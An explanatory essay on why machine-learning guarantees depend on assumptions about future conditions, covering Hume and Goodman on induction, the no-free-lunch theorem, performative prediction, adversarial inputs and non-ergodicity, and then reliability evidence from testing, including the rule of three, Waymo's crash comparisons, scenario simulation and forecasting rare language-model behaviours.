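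*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trained a robot model called DILL to rely on features that stay the same when a scene's appearance changes. Under four kinds of visual change that were absent from its training images, DILL succeeded 69.1% of the time on average, 11.4 percentage points more than the best existing model in the comparison. DILL's training images had been artificially varied, but ordinary training on the same images gave worse results under all four kinds of change, so the variety of the images does not fully explain the gain. The existing model did better than DILL when only the background or the lighting changed.

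## In what sense are future conditions unknown in principle?

Importance weighting, invariant learning and group DRO all require someone to specify in advance how conditions might change. Often nobody can, because future conditions can be unknown in at least five different senses. More data would help with some of these much more than with others.

| What is unknown | Example for a network that reads road signs | Would more data help? |
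|---|---|---|
| Which inputs an unchanged distribution will produce next | Tomorrow's images from the same routes | Yes. The estimate of average error improves, although a particular image can still surprise |
| Which distribution from a describable family will apply | The share of night images on new routes | Yes, if the data include both day and night |
| Which new kinds of input will appear | A type of sign that did not exist during training | Mostly after the new kind has appeared |
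| How the system's own use will change its surroundings | Pedestrians who step out because they trust the vehicles to stop | Old data help little, but data collected during use can help |
| What an adversary will choose | A sticker that someone designs to make a sign unreadable to the network | Only against attacks similar to those in the data |

Even the two easiest cases depend on something staying the same. A held-out test assumes that the whole distribution won't change, and a calculation for a new mixture of day and night assumes that the error rate within each won't change. Philosophers have long asked what could justify such assumptions.

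### Hume and Goodman on learning from the past

The philosopher David Hume published the classic argument in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* in 1748. He asks what reason we have to expect that the next loaf of bread will nourish us as past loaves did. Logic alone cannot prove that it will, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot prove it either. Every argument from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using one to support that assumption would be circular.

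The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* suggests that exchangeability may be a natural way to formalise Hume's supposition, because it makes the order of past and future observations irrelevant. An engineer who defends exchangeability on the grounds that test results have predicted later performance well in the past is making the circular argument that Hume describes.

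Hume asked what our expectations rest on, and answered that they rest on custom or habit rather than reasoning. He did not recommend that people stop learning from experience, and wrote that "none but a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.

Even if the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in which respects, as the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out. He invented the word "grue", whose definition Chow reproduces in *Goodman's original definition of grue*. A thing examined before time t is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for every emerald not examined before t.

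"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but course notes from the University of Notre Dame show that "green" can be defined in the same way. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, which also mentions a time. One could also respond that induction works only for natural properties, such as being green, but then we need a way to tell which properties are natural.

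Slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society describe a real case with the same structure. Until 23 March 1962, every test of the gas xenon had found it chemically inert. Those tests fitted both the rule "xenon never reacts" and the odd-looking rule "tests find no reaction before 23 March 1962 and find one afterwards". That evening, the chemist Neil Bartlett made xenon react with platinum hexafluoride. The result differed because Bartlett had tried a condition that the earlier tests did not cover, not because xenon had changed.

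### Three observations and two rules

A small data set makes the problem exact. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We observe that it gives 4 for the input 4, 8 for 8, and 11 for 11. Two rules that fit are

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

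where arithmetic wraps around at 19, as it does at 12 on a clock. The product in f₂ is zero at all three observed inputs, so the rules agree there. At x = 12, f₁ gives 12, while f₂ gives 12 + 8 × 4 × 1 = 44, which wraps around to 6. The rules disagree at all 16 inputs that we have not observed.

Most people would choose f₁, perhaps because straight lines form a small set of functions and statistical theory gives reasons to prefer small sets. But there are 19² = 361 straight lines of the form a₁x + a₀ and exactly as many functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, including f₂. The size of the sets therefore gives no reason to prefer f₁, even though the second set looks tailored to the data. The choice between the rules must rest on something other than the three observations.

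About 288 quintillion (19¹⁶) functions fit the data. For any unobserved input, exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible output. A fourth observation would rule out f₁, f₂, or both, but leave 19¹⁵ functions that still differ on every remaining input.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert used this kind of counting to prove a general theorem about learning algorithms. Its simplest form concerns a finite set X of inputs and a finite set of k possible labels. A target function gives each input its correct label, so there are k^|X| possible targets, where |X| is the number of inputs. An algorithm receives n < |X| labelled examples, whose inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution that gives every input a nonzero probability. The algorithm's off-training-set error is the probability that it mislabels a new input drawn from that distribution, given that the input was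 not among the examples.

Let E(f, A) be the average off-training-set error of algorithm A over all training samples when the target is f. The no-free-lunch theorem states that

(1/k^|X|) · Σ E(f, A) = 1 − 1/k

for every algorithm A, where the sum covers all possible targets f. With two labels, every algorithm has an average error of exactly ½. Wolpert's general version also allows noisy labels and some other measures of error.

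*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the proof with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we know whether six of the kinds are tasty. There are four ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one case. Its average error over the four cases is therefore ½.

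Engineers often use cross-validation, which compares algorithms on data held out from training and selects the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorem implies anti-cross-validation, which selects the algorithm with the most errors, does just as well on average over all targets.

Wolpert uses the uniform average to show that an algorithm which beats chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. He does not claim that all targets are equally likely in the real world. A non-uniform distribution could favour either method, so someone who prefers cross-validation needs a reason to think that the real distribution of problems suits it, not just that it is non-uniform.

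### Why some assumptions may be better than others

Averaging over all targets is a strong assumption. It treats the label of every unseen input as a fair coin toss (or a roll of a fair k-sided die), whatever the data have shown. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible, and argue that Wolpert needs to justify this average as much as anyone else needs to justify a different one. They still accept the weaker conclusion, which requires no averaging, that every algorithm that uses only data performs badly in some situation where another algorithm performs well.

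The success of learning is evidence that our world has regularities. If labels were coin tosses, the chance that a two-label classifier would make 100 errors or fewer on 10,000 new test examples would be less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰, yet engineers routinely see such results. As Hume would point out, though, these results could still come from a world whose regularities end tomorrow.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe these regularities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. Almost all possible data sets are complex, but the paper argues that real problems tend to produce simple ones and that neural networks are also biased towards simplicity. It shows that networks designed for images can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained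 language models, whose weights are random, tend to generate simple sequences.

Ebtekar and colleagues object that past success cannot ultimately justify such a preference. If we treat each past learning problem as one observation and average over all possible sequences of problems, the no-free-lunch theorem applies again, and we learn nothing about the next problem from the past ones. They propose preferring rules that can be written as short programs given the information and tools we already have, a preference that does not come from the data. No computer can carry out the ideal form of this method, but another method can predict much better than the ideal form only if its program already contains information about the data. This is a reason to prefer some assumptions, but it does not prove that the next problem will be simple.

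The data may be simple because the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider the possibility that people make data simple through how they classify things, collect examples and assemble data sets. If that explains much of the simplicity, a network could lose some of its advantage when it moves from carefully assembled data to a raw camera feed, even if the world has not changed.

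In practice, engineers can usually defend a narrower assumption than the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who hold that each inductive inference has its own local assumption. Someone who uses a road-sign network next year needs to assume, among other things, that stop signs will look much as they do now, and can ask the road authority whether it plans to change them. The authority's answer also depends on assumptions, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, so the demand for justification never ends. But a claim about stop signs is much easier to check than one about the whole universe.

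### Conditions that nobody has listed

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. An insurer with records of thousands of similar houses faces risk, because it can estimate how often such houses burn. An entrepreneur who launches an unprecedented product faces uncertainty, because they have no similar cases from which to calculate a probability.

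Sometimes people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and sometimes they cannot even list all the outcomes. Fauriat (2026) focuses on the second case in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a paper whose prose a language model generated under the author's direction. Every analysis includes a finite number of variables and categories, and Fauriat argues that the error bars do not widen to account for anything left out. For example, financial models before 2008 left out the possibility that mortgages in many regions would fail together, so their error bars did not reflect that risk.

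Ordinary classifiers have the same limitation. A network trained to recognise 40 types of road sign divides a total probability of 100% among those 40, even when the sign in the image is of a type that did not exist during training.

The National Academies use the term "open worlds" for settings in which new things keep appearing, such as unfamiliar objects, vehicles or diseases. New things appear even within a system's operating domain, the conditions under which it is designed and permitted to work. For example, a company might restrict its driving system to motorways in daylight and good weather. The system would then avoid night and fog, but it could still encounter a new kind of vehicle.

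According to the National Academies, systems in open worlds must detect novelty, respond appropriately and keep adapting. When a new kind of vehicle appears, engineers have to collect training and test data about it, retrain the network and adjust how the system plans its path. This improves the system but replaces the network they originally tested. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that stress test results for one trained network may not hold for a retrained one.

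Fauriat's claim that formal methods cannot address such gaps from inside an analysis is too strong if it means that data provide no information about novelty. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a simple estimate of how often new kinds of object appear. If a log of 10,000 objects contains 30 kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next object will be of a new kind is about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. This assumes that the objects are i.i.d. and that the people who keep the log can recognise a new kind. The estimate also gives no information about what the new objects will be or how the network will respond to them.

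### Predictions that change what they predict

A system can also change the conditions in which it works. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will default. If the bank considers an applicant risky, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution that results when people use a model with weights θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss under that distribution:

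PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary risk is calculated over the same distribution P for every model. Here, each model has its own distribution, so a bank that compares two models on the same old records does not learn how either would perform in use.

Suppose the true default rate for one group of borrowers is 6% plus 0.4 times the rate the bank predicts. Old records, from before the bank set interest rates by predicted risk, show a default rate of 6%. A model trained on them predicts 6%, the bank raises its interest rates accordingly, and 8.4% of borrowers default. After the bank retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 8.4%, which leads to a default rate of 9.36%. Further retraining brings the predicted and actual rates closer to 10%, where they are equal. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that has reached this point performatively stable, because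 retraining it on the data that result from its use would not change it.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. The stable prediction of 10% has an average squared error of 0.09 (counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0). If the bank predicted that nobody would default, it would charge less interest, only 6% would default, and the average squared error would be 0.06. The prediction of zero understates the default rate but has a lower performative risk.

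Retraining does not always converge. If each predicted percentage point added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of 0.4, every round would lead to more defaults than the last until nearly everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the distribution. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to neural networks. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution, which excludes cases where people gradually learn how to respond to the model.

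Predictions can also prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 synthesis of this research, gives the example of a medical prediction meant to help prevent a disease. If doctors act on a warning and the patient stays healthy, a useful prediction may look like an error in the records.

Language models can alter their own future training data because people publish the text the models generate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes earlier findings that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety in the original data. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports proofs that such retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

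Collecting more records from before a system's introduction does not reveal how people will react to it. A bank can learn more by varying interest rates at random in a limited trial and measuring the effect on defaults. But a trial with a few hundred borrowers may not show what happens when every bank uses the same model.

### Conditions that an adversary chooses

Some people change their behaviour to influence a model's output. For example, loan applicants might rearrange their debts to improve their credit scores. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction, because the distribution of the data depends on the model.

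An adversary can make a network's average error rate irrelevant. If a network misclassifies 1% of images and an attacker can find and present only those images, its error rate under attack is 100%. The attack uses only errors the network already makes. A larger random test would measure the 1% more precisely but would not limit what the attacker can do.

Training a network on adversarial examples helps it resist similar ones, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with images of digits. But an attacker can respond to the retrained network with a different method. A guarantee must therefore cover every input the attacker could produce, which requires an assumption about the attacker's abilities, such as a limit on how much each pixel can change. The National Academies point out that people have also fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects. A limit that allows only small changes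 to each pixel does not cover stickers, because they change a few pixels by a large amount.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the problem is much more general. Their argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of a quantity over one sufficiently long run equals its expected value over all possible runs. It is non-ergodic if the long-run average differs from that expected value or never settles down.

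The argument is that guarantees in machine learning require training and deployment data to come from the same distribution. But human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which behave non-ergodically, so the deployment distribution will always differ from the training distribution. A low error in training and testing therefore guarantees nothing about future performance.

The first step is correct for the standard guarantees, but the last step does not follow from non-ergodicity. Imagine a box with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the pick, every toss has a 50% chance of heads, and the tosses are exchangeable, so their distribution doesn't change over time. But the share of heads in one long run approaches 90% or 10% rather than 50%, so the process is non-ergodic.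 It is still easy to learn, because after 20 tosses we almost certainly know which coin we have and can then predict each toss with 90% accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith first define ergodicity for systems that preserve a probability measure, which means that the distribution stays the same over time. Such a system can be ergodic or non-ergodic, so a system can be non-ergodic without its distribution shifting.

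Landgrebe and Smith also describe a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The expected gain is 5% per round, yet nearly every player eventually loses almost everything, because the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. Wealth is non-ergodic, and its distribution changes from round to round. But the multipliers are i.i.d., so a model of the multipliers remains correct in every round. Whether the future looks new therefore depends partly on which quantity the model describes. Landgrebe and Smith caution that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems. They may be right, but if so, something other than non-ergodicity must explain why.

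Ergodicity does not prevent distribution shift either. Suppose a climate switches at random between a wet and a dry state, about once every 50 years. This process is ergodic, since a run of many thousands of years would contain both states in the right proportions. But a network trained on ten years of data may have seen only the wet state.

Non-ergodicity is a problem when people apply an average to a single case. For example, a fleet's average error rate would be wrong for a vehicle that always drives at night, no matter how long it drives.

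A model without a guarantee may still work adequately even if the distribution changes. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested on new ImageNet photographs had no guarantee for the new collection. They were less accurate there, but the best still labelled most of the photographs correctly. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. If so, non-ergodicity alone does not make a good response impossible, and their argument that machines cannot do the same depends on their separate claim that mathematics cannot model what brains do.

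Landgrebe and Smith also conclude that machines will never achieve general intelligence. But current AI systems carry out long software tasks and have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so they can do more than repeat their training data.

### Guarantees and reasonable expectations

A prediction can be reasonable without a guarantee if its assumptions are plausible. Suppose we draw 100 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and 90 are white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would calculate the chance that the next ball is white: (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 89%. The calculation assumes that the draws are exchangeable and that, before the first draw, every proportion of white balls was equally likely. The first 100 draws can't rule out that someone will secretly replace the balls before the next one.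 But if we have watched the urn throughout, 89% is a much better answer than "anything could happen".

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are, but accepts that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win, but not each of its moves.

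Because future conditions are unknown in principle, no guarantee about them is possible without assumptions, but some expectations are still better founded than others. Engineers who expect a neural network that reads road signs to keep misreading about 1% of them next month are assuming that the signs, routes and cameras will stay much the same. They may be wrong, but they have better reasons for their expectation than someone who expects every stop sign to turn blue.

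## How much can testing and operating experience show?

An error rate of 1% is easy to measure, because a network with that rate will misclassify about 100 of 10,000 test images. Many systems must fail far less often. Aircraft designers, for example, commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A system anywhere near this target will almost certainly pass every test, so engineers have to work out what they can infer from seeing no failures.

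### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the zero-error case of the exact held-out test bound. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.74/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.30/n.

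For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace trials. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. Even then, the limit holds only if the system doesn't change, the test conditions match those in use, and somebody notices every failure.

Error rates in machine learning are usually much higher than those sought in safety-critical systems. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' study of machine learning in such systems, said at a webinar that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 per cent performance, whereas in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹" (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Taken literally, these error rates differ by a factor of at least 30 million. The two figures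 don't measure quite the same thing, since a misread image need not cause an accident, and a vehicle that processes ten images a second gets many chances to correct itself. But the surrounding system would have to catch nearly all of the network's errors to close a gap of that size.

### Attempts to avoid the long test

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could justify such low failure rates with less testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered the practice of repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They concluded that this would still take far too much testing.

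They also considered redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with failures of the other, the joint rate is 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. Showing that coincident failures are rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour would take another 3 billion hours of testing. Without that testing, the 10⁻¹⁰ figure rests on an untested assumption of independence. The assumption is especially doubtful for two neural networks trained on the same images, because any case missing from the images is missing from both networks' training.

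Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by asking what a good record predicts. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t·e^(−λt), and the chance of surviving a further s hours is

∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s).

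A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has a 99.9% chance of surviving another 10 hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000. Roughly speaking, a record without failures supports high confidence only for a period much shorter than the record.

Both papers are about what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service. Neither shows that highly reliable software cannot exist, and some aircraft software has since built an excellent record in use. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than tests, such as experience with similar products, and found that it could add some confidence but not enough to reach 10⁻⁹.

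### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with test results. It starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updates that distribution as results arrive. When there are few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely know enough to specify a whole distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that inventing the missing details risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

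Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this value". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

For example, engineers want to be 95% confident that a vehicle has at most one crash per million miles. Simulations and design reviews have already made them 90% confident that the rate is at most one per 10 million. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly one crash per 10 million miles, and the remaining 10% just above one per million, where a bad vehicle is hardest to expose. After n crash-free miles, the odds that the vehicle meets the requirement are

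(0.9/0.1) · e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷)·n).

The engineers reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after about 830,000 miles, compared with the 3 million miles required by the rule of three. If they had started with only 50% confidence, they would have needed about 3.3 million miles, so a weak prior does not reduce the mileage needed here.

The saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence, which has to support a claim ten times stronger than the one the road test is meant to establish. A failure can also undo it quickly. Suppose the engineers add that the rate cannot be lower than one crash per 100 million miles. A million miles without a crash would give them about 96% confidence, but one crash in that distance would leave them with about 19%. (Without the added lower limit, they would have none, because the least favourable prior would put the 90% on a vehicle that never crashes.)

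*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make the required testing feasible when engineers already have fairly high confidence in a vehicle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies it to gradual release through "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company begins with a limited deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. Small steps are easier to justify because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without one, but a 91% chance of running for a tenth of that time.

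### How far a vehicle must drive

People crash so rarely that it takes a great deal of driving to show that autonomous vehicles are as safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the American rate that the RAND Corporation used in a 2016 analysis, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

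A safe fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have a 22% chance. Measuring the death rate to within about 20% requires observing roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

In the RAND analysis *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be driven hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far, so test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the vehicles went on sale.

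### What 271 million miles show

Ten years later, the robotaxi operator Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles without human drivers, mostly by carrying passengers. Its latest crash comparison, published in September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as known.

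| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. Whether deaths alone differ is still an open question, because Waymo does not report deaths separately and considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

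The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. Companies must report even minor robotaxi crashes to the federal government, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, but Waymo's cars still had 74% fewer than expected. The other two rows have no such correction, so their reductions are probably too small.

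Waymo compares its robotaxis with all human drivers in the areas it serves, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis affect safety on today's roads. Attentive, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. A comparison with newer cars is a partial check. In an insurance study of 25 million Waymo miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models.

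Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where in each city its vehicles drive, but not for the time of day. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same general approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The exact Poisson method gives an interval of about 59–75% for this reduction. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to its own figure. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer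 crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because companies do not have to publish it. No other robotaxi operator publishes its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other operators' crash rates.

### New software, new cities and freeways

All these totals describe the past. They apply to next year's robotaxis only if the vehicles and their surroundings stay similar enough, and both are changing.

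Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. This gives narrower confidence intervals, but the result is an average over systems that have since changed. D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests showed that a retrained network's performance cannot be assumed to match its predecessor's. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a single release would have to drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash to show that it does better. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could collect this evidence within weeks of a release, but not before the release.

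*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* mentions methods that carry over evidence from an older version of the software if engineers can justify assuming that the change is an improvement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* doubts that engineers can justify this assumption for machine learning, because nobody can explain in enough detail how an update alters a network's behaviour.

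An update also makes failures less independent. If one person falls asleep at the wheel, other drivers are no more likely to do so, but every robotaxi with the same faulty software may make the same mistake on the same day. A long safe record under earlier software doesn't show that the harm such an update could do is limited.

Waymo reports no serious crashes in three of its areas, but the rule of three gives very different upper limits on the rate of serious crashes in each, because Waymo has driven different distances there. All rates in the table are per million miles.

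| Area | Miles without a serious crash | Human rate | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the distance driven in Atlanta, so even a record of no serious crashes there is compatible with a serious-crash rate higher than that of human drivers.

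Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that in October 2026 the company was expanding in places including Nashville, Orlando and San Diego, none of which is in the crash comparison. There is some reason to expect similar results in new cities, because Waymo's rate of injury crashes varied only between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles across the five areas compared, while the human rate varied between 1.95 and 6.71. But none of the five areas has much snow, so their similar rates are little evidence of how Waymo would perform in a snowy city.

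The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) describes vehicles that drove past signs announcing closed ramps. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two further recalls in November 2026, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where people direct traffic by hand. The low crash rate was real, but it was measured on surface streets and mostly in ordinary traffic.

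### Testing rare events on purpose

Rare events take a long time to encounter on the road, so engineers use scenario testing. They list situations that might cause trouble and test each one on a track or in a simulator. The overall failure rate is the average of the scenarios' failure rates, weighted by how often each scenario occurs on the road.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 simulations of this event. The estimated rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.02, or one collision in 5 million trips. Ordinary driving would need about 100 million trips to produce 20 such collisions. But if pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times as high, and more simulations of the same scenario will not reveal the error.

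Waymo used this approach to study deaths, because it has driven too few miles to measure its death rate directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about whether the software avoids mistakes that people make, but much weaker evidence about whether it avoids mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving past a ramp-closure sign, because records of human crashes contain few of them.

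The National Academies recommend data sets that divide a task into scenarios and record how much harm could result in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable for a range of scenario frequencies, rather than only for a single estimate of them. As with group DRO, they would not need exact frequencies, but they would need a complete list of scenarios.

Engineers can use a simulator more efficiently through importance sampling when failures occur only under extreme conditions. They draw conditions x from a distribution q in which failures are common, instead of the realistic distribution p, and multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), as in importance weighting.

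Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small drone crashes only in gusts above 5. The chance of a crash is about 2.9 in 10 million. If engineers simulate gusts centred on 5 instead of 0, about half of the simulated drones crash, and 1,000 runs, weighted to correct for the stronger gusts, estimate the true crash rate with a standard error of about 7.5% of that rate. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 600 million runs for the same precision.

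This precision applies only to the simulated world. Real gusts might follow Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which can have the same mean and variance but produces extreme values more often. The chance of a crash would then be about 1 in 1,500, more than 2,000 times as high. A sample of a few hundred gusts might not be enough to tell which distribution is right, because the two differ most in extreme values, which such a sample rarely contains. Importance sampling can also miss a second kind of failure. If the drone also crashes in gusts below −5, simulations centred on 5 will almost never include those crashes.

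### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Similarly, a developer might test a language model with a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate what will happen over many more queries than the developer has tested.

Jones and colleagues use the fact that a language model usually generates its answers partly at random. One answer shows only whether a harmful behaviour occurred, but each query has an underlying probability of producing that behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure this probability even when it is tiny, by generating many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. They can therefore estimate how likely the model was to give a harmful answer even when a set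 of queries has produced none.

Jones and colleagues looked at the highest elicitation probabilities in a test set and asked how they grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C·n^(−b),

where C and b are positive constants. The researchers estimated both from the ten highest values in the test set and extended the curve.

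Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 0.0001, and the riskiest 0.1% above 0.001. If Q is the threshold exceeded by the riskiest 1 in n queries, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a quarter with each of the next two tenfold increases in n, it reaches 3.89. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore e^(−3.89), or about 2%, although no query in a test set of 1,000 may have come near that value.

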